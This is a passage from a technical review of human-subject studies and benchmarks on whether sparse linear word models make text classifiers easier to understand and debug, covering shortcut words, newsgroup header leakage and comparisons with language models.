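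Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether the number of such steps predicts how well people can work out a model's answers. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on invented data with two, three or five inputs. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet that set out each multiplication, the addition and the final conversion to a probability. They then saw a slightly different input and had to say what the model would answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for the new ones. Guessing would be right half the time. The table covers the 930 participants who passed a basic check and said they had tried.

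| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

In a study by Slack and colleagues, more than a third of the participants got the wrong answer when they worked through a linear model with at most five inputs, even with a worksheet. The researchers suspect that some of them didn't understand the task. The arithmetic was also harder than it would be for text, because participants had to multiply inputs such as −220 by weights such as −0.09. Most words in a document appear only once, so a reader mainly has to add up weights.

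People took longer when a model required more steps. Their accuracy clearly fell as the number of steps rose for decision trees, but it showed no clear trend for logistic regression, perhaps because the models were all so small. Slack and colleagues had planned a version with ten inputs but dropped it because pilot participants took too long. Their results support counting steps as a rough measure of effort, but they don't show whether people understand a list of 300 words better than one of 3,000.

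Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of written rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. The rule sets in the experiment on length had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about a second to the time people took to answer, but length had no significant effect on accuracy. (According to the text, the effect on time was significant only for food, but the evidence in the table is stronger for medicines.) Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why longer rules affected speed rather than accuracy.

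New concepts slowed people down more than new lines did. Each new concept added about six seconds, and people were slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out in full. Grouping words may have the same drawback, because replacing ten words with a topic label shortens the list but makes the reader remember or look up what the label covers. The delay is probably shorter for a familiar idea such as spaceflight than for an invented fact about aliens.

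A lasso penalty can leave too many words in a real text classifier for people to understand it. *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (2016) reports that the penalty, with a negligible loss of performance, still left 6,932 words in a health classifier and 6,999 in a music classifier, numbers it calls "intractable for humans to understand". It describes the 100 words with the largest weights as easy to interpret, but the effect of adding or removing any word beyond those as very hard to predict. This is the researchers' impression, not a result from test subjects.

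Their alternative was to group related words into dictionaries, each with a single weight. The health model then had 24 weights covering 189 words, the music model had 27 covering 185, and both performed competitively with the full word models. Word models limited to 189 and 185 words did much worse. The dictionary models have far fewer weights than these limited models but use the same number of words, so whether they are simpler depends on which count matters to readers.

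### Two features or eight

The largest experiments on the number of features in a linear model used apartment prices instead of text. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The first three experiments compared a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area with one that used those two features and six more. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions.

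All participants saw the same apartments, with all eight facts about each. After rounding, the two models made identical predictions for nearly all of these apartments, so the groups received essentially the same advice and differed only in how the model looked. This is hard to arrange with real text classifiers, because using fewer words usually changes some of the predictions.

In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Of all the experiments on linear models, these most clearly support the idea that sparsity helps people predict a model's output.

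The advantage didn't extend to decisions. On ordinary apartments, people's own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions when they saw a model's two weights than when they used a model with eight hidden weights. Their estimates would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted the model's predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely.

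Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models overpriced it because they added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the layout. In both experiments, people who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it might have helped them spot the problem.

The last two experiments tested possible reasons for this. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw its weights corrected the mistake as well as the others did. The final experiment used only the two-feature model, with 800 people. Showing the weights again made people worse at correcting its mistaken prices, but there was no significant difference when a message pointed out the unusual layout. This fits the explanation that the weights distract people from the case itself.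 Guessing the model's prediction accurately may also have hurt participants in the first two experiments, because they had just written down a figure that was too high and then stayed close to it.

Someone reading a text classifier's weights could be distracted in the same way. In a sarcastic review that begins "Great, another two hours of my life gone", the film classifier would add 1.20 for "great". Someone checking that sum might accept it and miss sarcasm they would have noticed if they had read the review first. Nobody has tested this with word weights, but asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's would be an easy precaution.

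Eight isn't necessarily a limit for word lists. Every apartment has a value for all eight features, but a short document contains only a few of the listed words. People also already know that "dull" is a criticism, while few know how much a bathroom adds to the price of a Manhattan apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the eight-feature model's negative weight for the total number of rooms may also have confused people, so the number of features may not have been the only source of difficulty.

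### Guessing and editing hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest experiment on text. Its 173 participants worked with classifiers trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at best on this task, so they can't predict a classifier's answer just by working out the right one. A logistic regression on single words reaches 87.8%, and BERT, a neural language model, reaches 89.8%.

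For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed the classifier's answer and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence or change its answer. They saw the effect of each edit immediately. They were not allowed to change the guest's experience of the hotel, but replacing "My husband and I" with "We" was allowed. Twenty of the reviews were for training, and some groups saw these with the words that mattered to the classifier highlighted. The other ten were for testing and had no highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal had found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they were tested.

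Each group with BERT saw one of four kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model to BERT's behaviour on variations of one review. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly BERT's output responds to each word along a path from a neutral input to the review. The other two came from a linear word model. To make it imitate BERT, Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained it on BERT's labels for them. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. One group saw the linear model's weights as highlights, and another saw the highlights and a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

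In the table, a "flip" is a review for which a participant got the classifier to change its answer. The last column gives the average drop in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Flips in training | Flips in the test | Confidence drop in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word model, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Word model, its weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
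| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights and the 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

With the word model, seeing the weights more than quadrupled the share of flips in training, but almost none of this increase carried over to the test. The paper's text describes the larger drop in confidence in the test as significant at the 5% level, but the table marks it as significant only at the 10% level. The table is more likely to be right, since its 95% interval for the difference, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

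Guesses about the word model stayed close to chance with or without weights. Participants always guessed before any highlights appeared, so their guesses reflect what they had learned from earlier reviews. People might still be able to use a list of weights while looking at it. A modest benefit to guessing also remains possible, because with 25 people in each group, the interval for the effect runs from −2.1 to 6.7 points.

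Editing is easier than guessing because it takes less knowledge. In the film review from the beginning, someone who knows only that "great" has a large positive weight can delete the word and change the classifier's prediction. To guess the prediction, they would have to add up, at least roughly, the weights of all the words that matter. Arora and colleagues give much the same reason for preferring the editing task, and the results in their table support it, since the editing task showed differences between the explanations and the guessing task didn't.

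The group that saw the list of 40 words did best. Its members flipped the classifier's prediction on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations, even though the list was no longer on the screen. About one in five of their edits used a word from the list. This is the strongest evidence that a short word list can teach people something lasting about a text classifier. Surprisingly, the list came from a linear model, while the classifier was BERT.

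This result is weaker evidence that the list itself made the difference. The group that saw only highlights from the same linear model flipped 21.3%, and the 95% intervals for the two groups overlap. The list also did not improve guessing. No group received such a list for the word model, where it would have contained the classifier's actual weights.

The experiment can't show whether fewer words would have helped, because every participant who was given the word model had the same one. Arora and colleagues chose its penalty by cross-validation but don't report which kind was selected, so the model may have been sparse or dense.

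### Highlights can persuade without informing

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used the same collection of hotel reviews to test whether a classifier helps people spot the fake ones themselves. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine that was 87% accurate. In each review, highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights but did not show which class they favoured. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

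| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy in spotting fakes |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| Its answer, and highlights shaded by weight | 72.5% |
| Its answer, and a statement that it is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Word highlights shown without the classifier's answer raised participants' accuracy only slightly. Adding them to the answer raised it by more than ten points, almost as much as adding a statement of the classifier's accuracy. A simpler explanation than better understanding is that the highlights made participants follow the classifier more often. The classifier was right far more often than they were, so anything that made them follow it more would have made them more accurate.

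Lai and Tan checked this by highlighting words at random for another group. People followed the classifier's answer 78.7% of the time with the real highlights. With the random ones they followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more than with no highlights. So part of the effect came from the weights, and part came from simply seeing an explanation. People also followed the classifier more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy.

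Highlights that improve people's judgement should help them reject the classifier's mistakes. In all five versions that showed the classifier's answer, participants followed correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the difference was significant only in the version with the accuracy statement and the one with random highlights. It wasn't significant with the real highlights, so there is little sign that they helped people recognise when to disagree.

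Some participants did learn from the highlights. One said they noticed that the fake review among the training examples was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan think the highlights might not have helped at all without the training examples, and they suggest giving people a tutorial on the important features.

How many highlighted words a reader needs depends on the task. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) deleted words from documents in order of their contribution until the classifier changed its answer. For a ridge logistic regression, this meant deleting an average of 4.5% of the words in a film review and 16% of the words in a post about atheism or Christianity. Nguyen suggests that one strong word such as "terrific" can determine how a review is classified, whereas the evidence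 for a narrow topic is spread over many words. A short explanation of one decision may therefore work well for sentiment, even if the classifier needs a long list of words overall.

Nguyen also showed crowd workers documents with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess which label the classifier had assigned, including for documents it had got wrong. All these labels came from a neural network, so the results don't bear directly on linear models, but they help show whether measures based on deleting words can stand in for tests with people. Those measures agreed only moderately with the workers' performance, and other factors also affected the workers' judgements.

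### A sparse and a dense layer, side by side

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, compared sparse and dense linear models in tests with people, but the features were visual patterns instead of words. A neural network for recognising objects first computes features from a photograph, and its last layer is a linear classifier that adds them up with different weights for each class. This layer is usually dense, with 2,048 features per class. Wong and colleagues retrained it with the elastic net, which left 20 to 30 features per class and reduced accuracy on a standard collection of photographs from 74.0% to 72.2%.

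Participants saw pictures illustrating five of the features used for one class, picked at random, along with their weights. Without seeing the class's name, they had to say which of three photographs the model would consider most likely to belong to it. Across 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The result held whether or not the chosen photograph really showed an object of that class, so people weren't succeeding just by recognising the object.

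The 27-point gap is large compared with the hotel-review experiment, where no explanation changed the accuracy of people's guesses by more than about four points. But participants saw a much larger share of the sparse model than of the dense one. The five features they saw are a sixth to a quarter of what the sparse layer uses for a class, and about 0.2% of what the dense layer uses.

Seeing only some of a dense model's weights can mislead a reader, as the film classifier shows. Suppose a review contains "great" once, "plot" three times and "but" three times, and no other word with a weight. The dense model gives it a negative score, 1.20 − 0.90 − 0.60 + 0.10 = −0.20. Someone who has seen only the two largest weights and the bias would calculate 1.30 and expect a positive answer. The sparse version has only those two weights and the bias, so 1.30 is its correct score.

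Wong and colleagues compared dense and sparse versions of the last layer of a BERT model for film sentiment, keeping only the five most heavily weighted features in each. The dense layer's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, close to chance, but stayed at 91.3% when they removed only those five features. The sparse layer's accuracy was 90.4% both with all its features and with only its top five. The dense layer's top features also looked odd, as the second most prominent one for positive sentiment responded to negative words.

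The comparison may still be fair, because few people will read more than a small part of any model, and a short excerpt can describe a dense model badly even though it describes a sparse one well. But BERT's features overlap heavily, so five of them are easy to replace, and an excerpt showing the top words of a dense word model may leave out less. The five-feature test needs no human participants and would be simple to repeat on the word models from the ten-task comparison.

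### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether people understand a classifier better when it uses fewer words, one would train a ridge model and an OMP model on the same documents, limit OMP to about 100 words, and assign people at random to one of five groups:

- the sparse model with its full list of words and weights
- the dense model with its full list, which participants can search
- the dense model with only its 100 largest weights
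- the sparse model with no weights shown
- the dense model with no weights shown

The group that sees the dense model's top 100 words matters most for practice. If its members do as well as the people who see the sparse model, the benefit comes from the short display and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

The groups without weights test whether a sparse model is harder to predict by intuition. A post that mentions only "orbit" looks like a space post to any reader, but a model without "orbit" on its list would return only the bias. A dense model that uses "orbit" would behave more as readers expect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw something similar with the three-bathroom apartment, where people who couldn't see the weights seemed to assume the model would allow for the odd layout.

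Most of the test posts should get the same answer from both models, so that all the groups receive the same advice. Some of these should be posts that both models get wrong, as in Nguyen's experiment, because otherwise participants could succeed by classifying the posts themselves. A separate set of posts on which the models disagree would be especially informative, because someone who relies only on their own reading would give the same answer whichever model they had, and would be wrong about one of them.

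Participants would predict the model's answer with the list in view, name an edit that would change that answer, and later make more predictions without the list. They would also classify each post themselves before and after seeing the model's answer, which would show whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. How long they take also matters, because longer rules slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments without clearly affecting their accuracy.

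Such an experiment would need to be larger than the hotel review study by Arora and colleagues, in which 25 people per group made 30 predictions each, or 750 per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 55% to 60%, each group must make about 1,500 predictions, or 20 each from 75 to 80 people. The real number is higher because one person's answers tend to be similar. Adding groups with lists of 20 and 700 words would show where understanding starts to decline, which could then be compared with the classifier's accuracy at each length.

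## Does reading the word list reveal a classifier's faults?

Someone who can't predict a classifier's answers may still notice that it relies on the wrong words. In one well-documented case, the top five words of a dense newsgroup classifier were enough to show that it relied on a particular person's name and e-mail address. Fixing such a fault is harder than noticing it, because if someone deletes those words, the classifier can often use others in their place.

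### Shortcut words

A shortcut word predicts the label in one collection of documents for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. *RAZOR* (2024) gives "Spielberg" and "New York Subway" as examples that led a classifier to mislabel sentences. Like the actor's surname in the overfitting example, "Spielberg" can get a positive weight by accident, and the classifier may then label a negative review of one of his films as positive.

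*UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation as any case where a label is more or less likely than usual given some attribute of the text. By that definition, "dull" would count too. A reader can distinguish "dull" from "Spielberg" because "dull" is a criticism in any collection. The training documents alone don't show this difference, and neither do test documents from the same collection, which have the same chance correlations. *UNMASK* also points out that a model may use only some of the correlations in its training data, so a list of the words it does use leaves fewer correlations to check.

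A shortcut can cause errors even when it is rare in the training data. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews of one sentiment and trained a neural language model on the reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review that paired the name with the opposite sentiment. The effect was already significant at 0.1%.

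### E-mail headers in the newsgroup posts

Four of the ten tasks on which Skianis and colleagues compared methods come from the 20 Newsgroups collection. Its posts include headers, signatures and quotations from earlier posts. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a ridge model on four of the groups, using 7,831 words, and ranks each word by its weight times its average value in the training posts. The top five words for atheism are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Keith Allan Schneider posted from an address at caltech.edu, and replies to him quoted that address.

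With headers, signatures and quotations removed, the top five words become "don" (what is left of "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post". None is as plainly wrong as "caltech", but only "religion" has much to do with atheism.

Removing this material also lowers the scores. On the same four groups, scikit-learn reports an F-measure of 0.882 for naive Bayes on the original posts. It falls to 0.773 if only the test posts are stripped, and to 0.770 if the training posts are stripped too. Retraining without the headers therefore recovered none of the loss, though it should have recovered some if their only effect had been to keep the classifier from learning words about the topic. Stripped posts are harder to classify, partly because the quotations contained text about the topic, so the fall of 11 points overstates how much the classifier relied on shortcuts.

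In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran a better test, using documents from a different source than the training posts. They trained a nonlinear support vector machine to tell atheism posts from Christianity posts. The header word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were about atheism. They then removed many such words from the data by hand, trained a second version, and tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.

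| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the classifier that does worse on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers side by side, covering at most six posts with at most six words of explanation for each, and the workers were good at picking the better classifier. Some of the explanations came from LIME, which chooses its words with the lasso and refits their weights by least squares, so the workers who saw these were in effect reading tiny sparse models, each describing one decision.

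Readers can also miss a shortcut when the word list shows it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separates posts about cryptography from those about electronics. For one post, LIME returned "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper calls relevant words that make the model seem very credible. But "sternlight" looks like a poster's surname and "netcom" like an internet provider, so these two are probably the same kind of clue as "keith" and "caltech".

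### Were the headers in the OMP experiments?

The paper by Skianis and colleagues doesn't mention removing headers, signatures or quotations. It only links to the collection's website. (Some copies, such as one on Hugging Face, come with this material already stripped.)

OMP would probably have chosen header words early if the headers were still there. The religion task uses the same two groups as Ribeiro and colleagues and has 863 training posts. If "posting" occurred once each in 22% of those posts, with the same 99% split between the groups, its starting score would be about 186. A word found in only one group would have to occur in 186 of that group's posts to match that score.

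None of the five words that Skianis and colleagues print for each method comes from a header, but these are only the words with the largest positive weights on the science task. Cleaning the data lowered the accuracy of Ribeiro's classifier on the newsgroup posts by 5.4 points, more than OMP's lead over the lasso on any of the four newsgroup tasks. Someone could find out whether the religion model relies on headers by retraining it and reading its 300 or so words.

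### A fake news corpus with too many shortcuts to delete

Many classifiers score above 98% on a popular collection of real and fake news, although they cannot check facts. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) used linear models to find out why. The collection contains 21,417 articles from Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier can score well by identifying the publisher.

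The most obvious leak is a field giving each article's subject. Real and fake articles have no subject labels in common, so a classifier using only this field got an F-measure of 1.000. On the text alone, a ridge logistic regression scored 0.9935. Verma then removed thousands of duplicate articles and the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Because of the duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles had also been in the training set. After both changes, the score fell only to 0.9814. Reading the word list could have exposed "Reuters" but not the duplicates, because a word list doesn't show which articles are in both sets.

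Verma next ranked the single words by the size of their weights and deleted the top ones from the vocabulary, along with any two-word phrases that contained them.

| Words deleted | F-measure | Shortfall from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 | 0.074 |

Removing 1,000 of the strongest words roughly quadruples the shortfall, but the accuracy is still far too high for a model that can't check facts. Verma concludes that the shortcut is a whole style of writing. The top words for real news include "said", "factbox" and the days of the week, while those for fake news include "video", "watch" and "getty images". A reader could recognise these newswire and web-publishing habits from a couple of dozen words, but deleting words wouldn't remove them.

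Two more tests support this diagnosis. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, the logistic regression's average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.999 to 0.902. On LIAR, a set of 1,267 political statements rated by fact-checkers, the model ranked a false statement above a true one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles average 415, so the difference in length may explain part of this failure.

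Deleting words and retraining is an older idea. *Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) used it to judge whether two texts have the same author, by repeatedly removing the best features and measuring how fast accuracy fell. A quick fall suggests that only a few superficial habits separate the texts. Verma ranked the words only once. Ranking them again after each round would also find words that become important once others are gone, so accuracy would probably fall faster.

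### People correcting a classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, gave 77 people half an hour to improve a naive Bayes classifier that sorted posts into hockey and baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled posts and used the ten words with the highest information gain. Forty people saw these words and could remove or reweight them, add others, and label more posts. The other 37 could only label posts.

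| | Could see and edit words | Could only label |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F-measure with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F-measure with every word in the labelled posts | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

On average, people who could edit the list removed 7.4 of the original ten words and added 34.5. They ended up with about 36, so the first comparison of F-measures is between 36 words picked mostly by people and ten picked by the program. When the classifiers could use every word, the people who had only labelled posts had the better classifiers. They had labelled almost four times as many posts as those who could edit the list.

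In the understanding test, participants had to say why a classifier trained on three new messages would make certain predictions. Most of the gap between the groups came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the editing group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the labelling group 2.8. But only the editing group could see the classifier's word list during the test, so their higher score doesn't show that they had learned more. It does show that people use a list to spot words they wouldn't otherwise suspect, which they need to do to find a shortcut.

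The scores can't show whether people removed shortcuts. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, and the classifier could use words from the sender line, so learning who posts about hockey would have raised its score.

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on their web pages. Crowd workers, who didn't know these pages existed, saw ten posts with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new version to other workers, for three rounds in all. This took under 11 minutes per classifier. Workers removed about 200 words when the program chose posts to cover as many important words as possible. Accuracy on the web pages rose, though less when the posts were picked at random. This is the best evidence that people with no training in machine learning can repair a text classifier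 by reading words, though the classifier was nonlinear and they never saw a full list of its words.

### A short list or the top of a long one

A sparse model's word list can be short enough to read in full, but people have to sort a dense model's list and read only the top. The scikit-learn example shows that this can work, but the results depend on the sorting rule. Ranking by weight alone can put common words far below rare ones, as when Martens and Provost found "xxx" only after the first 10,000 words. Ranking by weight times average value favors common words instead. A word that occurs in 1% of documents needs ten times the weight of one that occurs in 10% to rank equally, so a planted actor's name could end up far down the list.

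Correlated words cause trouble for both kinds of model because the words are interchangeable. Suppose four atheism posts each contain the header words "nntp", "posting" and "host" once, and four others contain "atheists". All eight are labelled +1. The table shows the weights on the header words as someone deletes them one by one and retrains. The ridge penalty is again half the sum of squared weights.

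| Header words deleted | OMP | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | one word at 1.00 | three words at 0.31 each |
| One | another word at 1.00 | two words at 0.44 each |
| Two | the last word at 1.00 | one word at 0.80 |

OMP lists only one header word at a time. A reader who sees only "host" may think it harmless, and if they delete it, the retrained model replaces it with another header word and makes the same predictions. Ridge lists all three header words, which are easy to recognise as a header when seen next to each other. Together they add 0.92 to a post's score, but each ranks well below "atheists", which has a weight of 0.80. A reader who goes a little further down the list will still find the three words, but in the fake news corpus the same kind of evidence was spread over more than a thousand words.

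Removing the source of the words is therefore safer than removing the words themselves. Stripping the header from every newsgroup post deletes all three at once, and scikit-learn's developers recommend it. But Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier still picked up the names of frequent posters after they removed the headers.

None of these studies compares sparse and dense word models. Verma tested only dense ones, Kulesza's participants all worked with the same kind of classifier, and Ribeiro's workers read explanations of single decisions. Wong and colleagues came closest. Their experiments on sparse layers included one on detecting spurious correlations, but the features came from deep networks.

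Researchers could test this directly by planting actors' names in film reviews, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* did, training OMP and ridge on the same reviews, and asking people to find the planted names in one model or the other. They would also have to record whether each model had learned the names. With 1,600 training reviews, a name planted in 1% of them occurs in only 16, so OMP might never select it. Only the ridge model would then contain a fault for people to find.

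## How do sparse word models compare with language models?

Language models now classify most kinds of text more accurately than either sparse or dense word models. In a 2025 comparison on 22 datasets, a fine-tuned language model outscored logistic regression on words by 11 points on average, though by a point or less on three datasets. A linear classifier can also take its features from inside a language model. A few of these features seem to work better than a full vocabulary for judging short film reviews. But using only a few is less accurate than using all of the model's internal values, and the features are much harder to interpret than words.

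### The accuracy gap

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, usually to predict missing or upcoming words. People turn one into a classifier either by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled documents, or by prompting it, which means describing the classes in words and asking which one a document belongs to.

In 2018, OMP or group OMP beat neural networks trained from scratch on most of the tasks that Skianis and colleagues tried. Training on large collections of text before fine-tuning has since reversed that result.

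*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compares three older methods using tf–idf word features with nine fine-tuned language models. The table shows one word model, one smaller language model (RoBERTa) and one larger one (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters). The scores are averages of macro-F1, the mean of the F-measures for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

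| Datasets | Logistic regression on words | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 on topic | 73.9 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| 8 on sentiment | 75.2 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| 3 large collections | 76.8 | 80.1 | 83.6 |

Cunha and colleagues report that the larger language models beat the older methods by about 7% on average, but their results table shows a bigger gap. Logistic regression averages 74.8 across all 22 datasets, and Llama 3.1 averages 86.1. Current language models are much stronger than Llama 3.1, so the gap may now be wider.

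Poor tuning of the word models doesn't seem to explain the gap. Even the weakest penalty that Cunha and colleagues tried for logistic regression may have been too strong, since *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) chose one about 25 times weaker after tuning. But Cunha and colleagues tried a much wider range of penalties for a linear support vector machine, and it also averaged 74.8.

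### Short texts and long ones

Word models appear to do worse on sentiment than on topic in the table above, possibly because most of the sentiment datasets contain single sentences. The pattern changes when the datasets are sorted by average length as well as by task. Each cell in the table below shows Llama 3.1's lead over logistic regression in points, with the three large collections included.

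| Task | Under 40 words on average | 65 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 15.7 (3 datasets) | 6.7 (10 datasets) |
| Sentiment | 17.1 (7 datasets) | 7.5 (2 datasets) |

Text length matters more here than the task. The film classifier from the beginning shows a likely reason. It gives "dull" a weight of −1.50, so a review that says only "Never dull" scores −1.40 with the bias, and the classifier gives it an 80% probability of being negative. In a long review, other words would probably outweigh this mistake, but a short one may contain only one or two informative words, so misreading one is enough to get the answer wrong.

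Two of the cells contain very few datasets, and five of the seven short sentiment datasets seem to draw on the same collection of film-review sentences, so they are far from independent. The language models were also at a disadvantage on long texts, because Llama 3.1 processed only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document, while the word models counted every word. Some documents were longer than that, so a higher limit might widen the gap. No dataset averages more than 269 words per document, so the comparison doesn't cover much longer texts such as contracts or books.

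### What the extra accuracy costs

Cunha and colleagues measured the time to train each model and apply it to its test documents. On 38,128 documents from the computer science bibliography DBLP, logistic regression took just over two minutes, RoBERTa 39 minutes and Llama 3.1 almost five hours. On one set of film-review sentences, the same models took 3.5 seconds, five minutes and 78 minutes. The larger language models took on average 590 times as long as the older methods. Fine-tuning one of them across the datasets emitted an estimated 170 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 1.2 to 6.5 kg for a word model.

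Prompting avoids the cost of training, but each prediction can be expensive. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned models similar to RoBERTa were at least as accurate as larger prompted models on every benchmark and cost a tenth to a hundredth as much per prediction. The comparison covered tasks with a fixed set of labels and included no word models.

Prompting is most useful when there are few labelled documents. A word model cannot learn a weight for a word that is missing from its training documents, so with ten labelled posts it ignores most of the vocabulary. A language model has already learned from other text that "orbit" and "shuttle" are related.

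However, labels for the right task can matter more than the type of model. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), logistic regression on word and character features scored 89.9% on 1,008 test items from six tasks, compared with 84.2% for a fine-tuned language model. Each logistic regression classifier was trained on examples of its own task, while the language model was trained on one general set of 2,818 examples, with none for the human resources task. The classifiers also used sequences of two to five characters, so their features would not make a readable word list.

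### Is the loss of accuracy real or assumed?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often assume, without checking, that an interpretable model must be less accurate. When the features are already meaningful, she wrote, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A simple model also makes mistakes in the data easier to find, and fixing them can raise accuracy. She also argued from theory that if the set of nearly equally accurate models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

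*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports this with the experience of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample, and that making them more complex did not improve performance. The interpretable models did slightly better than the opaque ones, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot.

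On text, the results of Cunha and colleagues support the advice to check, but they don't support a general expectation that the loss will be small. Logistic regression came within five points of Llama 3.1 on six of the 22 datasets and was more than ten points behind on twelve. The three datasets with almost no gap are these:

| Dataset | Logistic regression on words | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
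| 20 Newsgroups | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Reuters news, 90 categories | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.5 |
| Research abstracts (WOS-5736) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |

A word model was more accurate than RoBERTa on two of these datasets. The tie on Reuters is less encouraging for word models because all the methods do badly there. Some of the 90 categories have very few training examples, which is probably the reason. On 20 Newsgroups, headers and signatures may have helped every method, if the posts still contained them.

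Credit scoring differs from text classification because each entry in a credit record already summarises something relevant to the decision. Word counts discard word order, and no choice of weights can recover it. Many word models may be equally accurate, as Rudin's argument requires, but all may still be less accurate than a language model.

The word models of Cunha and colleagues were also dense, so a sparse one might do even worse, though on the newsgroup tasks a shorter word list lowered scores by a few points at most. For short texts, replacing a language model with word counts probably reduces accuracy much more than shortening the word list does, which is a reason to look for better features rather than use longer lists.

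### Picking a few neurons

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A linear classifier trained on these activations is called a probe. Probes are usually dense, but a sparse probe uses only a few activations.

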